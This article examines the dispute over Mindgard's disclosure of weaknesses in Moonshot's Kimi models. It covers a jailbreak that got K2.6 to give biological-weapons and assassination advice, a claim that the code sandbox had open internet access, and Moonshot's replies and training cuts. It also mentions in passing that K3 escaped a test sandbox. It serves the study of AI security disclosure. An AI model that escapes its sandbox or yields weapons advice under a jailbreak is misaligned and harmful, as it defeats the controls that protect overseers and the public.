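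The policy is clearer about reaching a silent company. It defines reasonable efforts as at least three attempts, using several methods of contact, over 30 days or more. After that, Mindgard may ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in. The press reported only two attempts, a week apart, and did not mention a coordinator. Mindgard may have made more attempts, but if it made only two, it fell short of its own standard.

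Other security firms are less patient. Under MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, a company has seven days to acknowledge a first email, and MDSec may publish sooner if it does not. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* notes that when a company stops responding, some researchers give it notice and then publish. Neither bdnews24 nor Ynet mentioned whether Mindgard warned Moonshot that a post was coming. A warning would have been easy to send, and it might have prompted Moonshot to reply, as the BBC's request later did.

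### China's rules on reporting flaws

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The same rules generally bar people from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless they first discuss an earlier date with the maker and the authorities approve it.

Moonshot is based in Beijing, so it could well have duties under these rules. It is less clear that a jailbreak, or a sandbox with too much internet access, counts as a flaw in a "network product", particularly when the product is a hosted service. If it does, the ministry may have learned of the weakness weeks before the public. The rules would be harder to apply to Mindgard, since it is a British firm that published on its own website, and China could do little to enforce them against it. Neither bdnews24 nor Ynet reported that Moonshot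 or Mindgard had invoked the rules.

### Moonshot's objection

Moonshot criticised Mindgard for making the weakness public, according to the Ynet report by וולמן, which does not give the company's reasons. It is also unclear whether Moonshot objected to the disclosure of the jailbreak, the infrastructure claim or both. Companies in such disputes usually complain that hackers may learn of a flaw from the publication and use it before the company can fix it.

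This complaint has some force for a hosted service like Kimi because customers have no control over Moonshot's sandbox. When researchers publish a flaw in software that people run on their own computers, those people can often switch off a feature or stop using the program until a fix arrives. Kimi's customers could stop uploading confidential files, but that would not protect outsiders whom hackers might attack from the sandbox.

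On the other hand, a company can usually fix a hosted service faster. Project Zero's extra 30 days gave users time to install a fix, but Moonshot's customers would have nothing to install. If the sandbox had an outside connection it should not have had, Moonshot might only have needed to change some settings, and 47 days would have been plenty. A redesign could take much longer.

Delaying publication of the jailbreak would not have let Moonshot fix the copies of K2.6 that people had already downloaded. The company had a better case for delaying publication of the infrastructure claim, because a fix could have removed that danger entirely.

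Outsiders also find it hard to tell when a company has fixed a hosted service. Silvanovich wrote that Project Zero had often struggled to agree with companies on whether a flaw was fixed, especially in code the companies do not ship to users. Moonshot might have fixed the weakness in August without telling anyone. If so, the post would have put nobody at risk, but Moonshot could have avoided much of the dispute by answering the email.

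### Garraghan's defence

Garraghan defended the decision on two grounds: Moonshot had known since 27 July, and key details of the jailbreak method had not come out.

The early notice is a reasonable defence if the email reached someone who could act on it. Mindgard sent it eleven days after K3's release, when Moonshot's staff were probably busy, and neither outlet reported which address it used. Still, a company that offers code execution to the public should have a monitored inbox for security reports. If Mindgard used the right address, Moonshot is mostly to blame for the silence.

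The argument about withheld details depends partly on how one reads Ynet's Hebrew sentence. It most likely means that Mindgard kept the details out of its public account, but it could also mean that Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem in July without explaining the method. Some firms begin that way. MDSec's first email gives no specifics and only asks for a secure way to send them. Mindgard, however, promises in its policy to send a full report at the start, with steps to reproduce the flaw and suggestions for fixing it. If Moonshot never received those, it had much less to work with during the 47 days.

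The defence of Mindgard's decision to publish is fairly strong if it withheld the details from the public. Project Zero considers announcing a flaw without explaining how it works to be of little use to attackers, because all complex software has flaws. In 2025 the team began announcing flaws within a week of reporting them to the vendor, long before giving any details. The infrastructure claim, as the press reported it, was hardly more specific than such an announcement.

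This reasoning may not fit Kimi well, though. Project Zero's reports usually describe one step in a longer attack, and an attacker needs time and skill to work out the others. The team acknowledges that attackers prefer published flaws that take little extra work, such as mistakes in a product's design. A jailbroken model with an open internet connection could be a flaw of this kind. Anyone with an account can try jailbreaks, and a hacker who had read that Kimi's sandbox might be open to the internet would know what to look for. The missing details would slow the hacker down, but perhaps only briefly.

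### Mindgard's earlier case and its commercial interest

Two months earlier, Mindgard had published an unfixed flaw in the coding tool Cursor. In *Cursor 0day*, posted on 14 July 2026, the firm said it did so because it had asked for updates for months without getting a meaningful answer. It had seen no sign that Cursor's maker had begun a fix or would warn its users, and it concluded that publishing was the only way left to protect them.

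These reasons apply only partly to Kimi. Moonshot had apparently been silent too, but Mindgard gave Cursor's maker about seven months and tried several ways of reaching it, including contacting its leadership and appealing publicly. Cursor's users could also protect themselves once they knew about the flaw, and the post explained how. Publishing a weakness in Moonshot's service could protect people mainly by pushing Moonshot to act.

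Publicity seems to get companies to respond. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, the maker of Cursor gave a detailed public response only after the July post. Moonshot replied only after the BBC called, though in its case a journalist's question may have been enough without a blog post.

Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, also stood to gain from the attention. Its disclosure policy allows for "media engagement" as well as posts on its blog and social media. A finding about K3 would attract more publicity in September, when the model was two months old, than the following spring. Moonshot had the opposite interest, since bad news about a new product could drive customers away.

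A fixed deadline helps keep such interests out of the decision, because the researcher cannot choose the most newsworthy day. Mindgard's policy, which has two deadlines and gives its own executives the final say, offers much weaker protection. The firm may well have had good reasons for choosing 12 September, but it could easily settle the doubt by publishing its emails to Moonshot with the technical details removed.

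## How Moonshot responded

Moonshot said it was reviewing the matter and talking to Mindgard. Neither bdnews24 nor Ynet reported any comment from the company on whether hackers could misuse the computers behind Kimi. Its known response is a statement to the BBC and an email to Mindgard. Only short extracts and paraphrases of these are public, mainly in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* and the Ynet report by וולמן. By early December 2026, Moonshot did not appear to have published the results of its review or announced a fix.

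### The review and the talks with Mindgard

According to bdnews24, Moonshot began an internal review after researchers jailbroke two Kimi models and got them to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Ynet also reported that the biological weapons advice prompted the review. Neither outlet specified whether the review covered the claim that hackers could use Moonshot's computing resources.

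The two problems would need different investigations. To understand the jailbreak, Moonshot's staff would study the instructions Mindgard used and work out why the model followed them. To check the infrastructure claim, the engineers who run the sandbox would look at its network settings and activity records. A sensible company would do both, since Mindgard probably raised both problems, but one worried about headlines on biological weapons might well start with the jailbreak and treat the infrastructure claim as less urgent. Neither outlet reported who was carrying out the review, when it would end or whether Moonshot planned to publish it.

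Moonshot also told the BBC that it welcomed scrutiny from outsiders. Ynet, reporting in Hebrew, quoted the company as saying it accepts comments and criticism as "a central pillar" of building better and safer AI. A company can say this whether or not a finding is true, so the statement is not evidence about the sandbox. It is also slightly at odds with Moonshot's long silence and its criticism of Mindgard for publishing. Inviting outsiders to test the sandbox would have been more convincing.

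The discussions with Mindgard had the best chance of settling the infrastructure claim, because Mindgard could explain what it had seen and Moonshot could check this against its records. Ynet reported that the talks covered the findings in general, which may include the claim. It added that Mindgard had not yet confirmed that Moonshot's answers satisfied its researchers, so Moonshot had apparently answered some questions by 1 October. Mindgard may have found the answers inadequate, or it may still have been checking them. Neither company seems to have announced how the talks ended.

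Ynet also wrote that Moonshot did not reject the findings. That sentence directly follows one about running code on Moonshot's computers, so "the findings" could easily cover both problems. If Moonshot had known that its sandbox had no outside connection, it could have briefly denied the claim and avoided some bad publicity. The lack of a denial is therefore evidence in Mindgard's favour, but only slight evidence, because companies often avoid confirming or denying anything during a review and the BBC may have asked mainly about biological weapons.

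### The "high refusal rate"

Moonshot wrote in the email to Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. Testers measure a refusal rate by sending a model harmful requests and counting the share it turns down. bdnews24 did not report the rate, which models Moonshot tested or whether the tests included jailbreaks.

Moonshot's statement and Mindgard's finding can both be true, because a model's refusal rate can depend heavily on whether the requests use a jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 plain requests for dangerous advice. Its refusal rate is 99%, which Moonshot could fairly call high. If someone then finds a jailbreak that gets the model to answer 900 of the same requests, the refusal rate for anyone using that jailbreak is 10%.

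"Such requests" probably meant requests for help with weapons and killing, which most of the coverage was about. A high rate for those requests may not apply to hacking, which K3 attempted in government tests published by NIST, the American standards agency.

Moonshot's reply concerns how often the model refuses harmful requests, but even a perfect refusal rate would not answer the claim about its infrastructure. Refusals affect which programs the model will write, while the sandbox's settings determine what those programs can reach when they run. Even if the model refused every harmful request, its harmless programs could still run in a sandbox with far too much internet access. Removing the sandbox's outside connection would make it fairly safe to host even a model that refused nothing, at least as far as attacks on other companies are concerned.

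Refusals offer some protection, because a hacker who can't get Kimi to write harmful code has less use for its sandbox. But they don't help once someone has jailbroken the model.

OpenAI gave a more useful answer in June 2026, after the BBC asked it about graphic images its chatbot would produce. It said it had added safeguards against that type of prompt. Mindgard's researchers reported that small changes to the prompt still produced worrying images. OpenAI's fix may have been poor, but outsiders could test it because the company had said what it changed. bdnews24 and Ynet did not report Moonshot telling the BBC of any change to K2.6 or its sandbox.

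### Kimi K3.1 Pro

About three weeks after the press coverage, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had limited the new model's hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) dates the announcement to Saturday 24 October, while *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) dates it to Friday, probably because of the time difference between Europe and Beijing.

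Moonshot limited the model's ability by changing what it learned from. As AsiaOne reported, the company removed material related to cyber-attacks from the training data and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. It kept the material that teaches general programming. To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts and gave both versions its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin reported results for two other models as well:

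| Model | Share of the test solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts made a difference only in comparison with a version that Moonshot did not release. K3.1 Pro solved almost two and a half times as much of the test as K3, so customers who switched from K3 got a model that was much better at hacking, though readers who saw only the headlines could easily think the opposite.

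Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would push forward the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". The scores fit this aim fairly well. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model on the test without the cuts, but scored slightly lower with them. Moonshot also argued that open-weight models can improve security by helping more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. This may be why it did not make deeper cuts, since a model needs many of the same skills to find flaws for defenders as for attackers.

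None of this shows that Moonshot fixed the service that ran K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training, so the work on it did not change K2.6. Moonshot does not seem to have withdrawn K2.6 either, since the menu on the same web page still listed it among the company's models.

Moonshot's change also did not address Mindgard's concern. Removing hacking material from a model's training makes it worse at hacking but does not affect the sandbox's internet connection. If the sandbox was too open in July, it would still be too open with a new model. The danger could even grow, because a jailbroken K3.1 Pro would probably be much more useful to a hacker than a jailbroken K2.6. The cuts would not make the new model harder to jailbreak either, since they reduce its hacking ability without making it more likely to refuse.

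In its post, Moonshot AI listed optimised "sandbox infrastructure" among improvements to the system that trains the model, where sandboxes give the model somewhere to practise. The stated purpose was to get reliable gains from more training, so the phrase could be mistaken for a response to Mindgard only if read out of context. The sandboxes that customers use may share some of this technology, but Moonshot did not say so.

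The company had other reasons to act in October. As Constantin noted, K3's escape from a test sandbox in August had drawn attention to the behaviour of the company's models. A week before the release, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne discussed the release alongside these proposals and wider fears about hacking, and did not mention Mindgard.

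Moonshot's stated reason applies mainly to downloaded copies of the model, which it cannot change. To address Mindgard's claim, Moonshot would have needed to change its hosted service, which it could do without retraining a model.

Moonshot may have done that too. The code-running tools have disappeared from its developer guide, though an ordinary product update could also explain this.

### Public records of other Moonshot flaws

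Other flaws in Moonshot's software have left a much clearer trail. At least two have CVE records, the numbered public entries for known security flaws. Both records date from 2026 and cover software that people download:

| | CVE-2026-17534 | CVE-2026-25046 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Kimi Code | Kimi Agent SDK |
| Severity, out of 10 | 5.5 (medium) | 2.9 (low) |
| Fixed in version | 0.27.0 | 0.1.6 |

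The details for Kimi Code, Moonshot's programming assistant, come from OSV's *CVE-2026-17534* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. Kimi Agent SDK is a set of components for building Kimi Code's agent into other programs. NVD's *CVE-2026-25046 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, lists the SDK's fixed version. NVD had not scored that flaw itself, so the severity comes from another database's entry, vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25046* (2026).

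These are different flaws from the weakness Mindgard described. Kimi Code is a program that people install themselves, while Mindgard's claim, as Ynet reported it, was about Moonshot's own computers. The two are easy to confuse because the Kimi Code record came out on 27 July, the day Mindgard first emailed Moonshot.

Someone with Kimi Code 0.26.0 can learn from these records that the flaw affects their version and install a newer one. Programmers can also read the code that Moonshot changed, since OSV links to it. For the Kimi Agent SDK, NVD links to a security notice in Moonshot's code repository. This notice shows that the company has publicly acknowledged at least one flaw and its fix, although this flaw was minor and did not affect end users.

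K2.6's customers have no version number to check for the sandbox, so they depend on Moonshot to tell them about a fix.

The CVE programme used to concentrate on software that customers install or control, but its current rules also allow records for flaws in hosted services, with a special label for flaws found only there. Microsoft has created such records since 2024 for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers do not need to do anything. Many companies still do not create them, because the rules generally let companies choose.

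A record for K2.6 would therefore be possible, and Mindgard could request one if Moonshot did not. The two companies might find it harder to agree that the service has a flaw. If Moonshot meant to block internet access from the sandbox and failed, that would probably qualify. If it allowed the access on purpose, it could argue that Mindgard had found a risky feature and that there was nothing to record. A record could name the affected part of the service and give the date of the fix instead of a version number.
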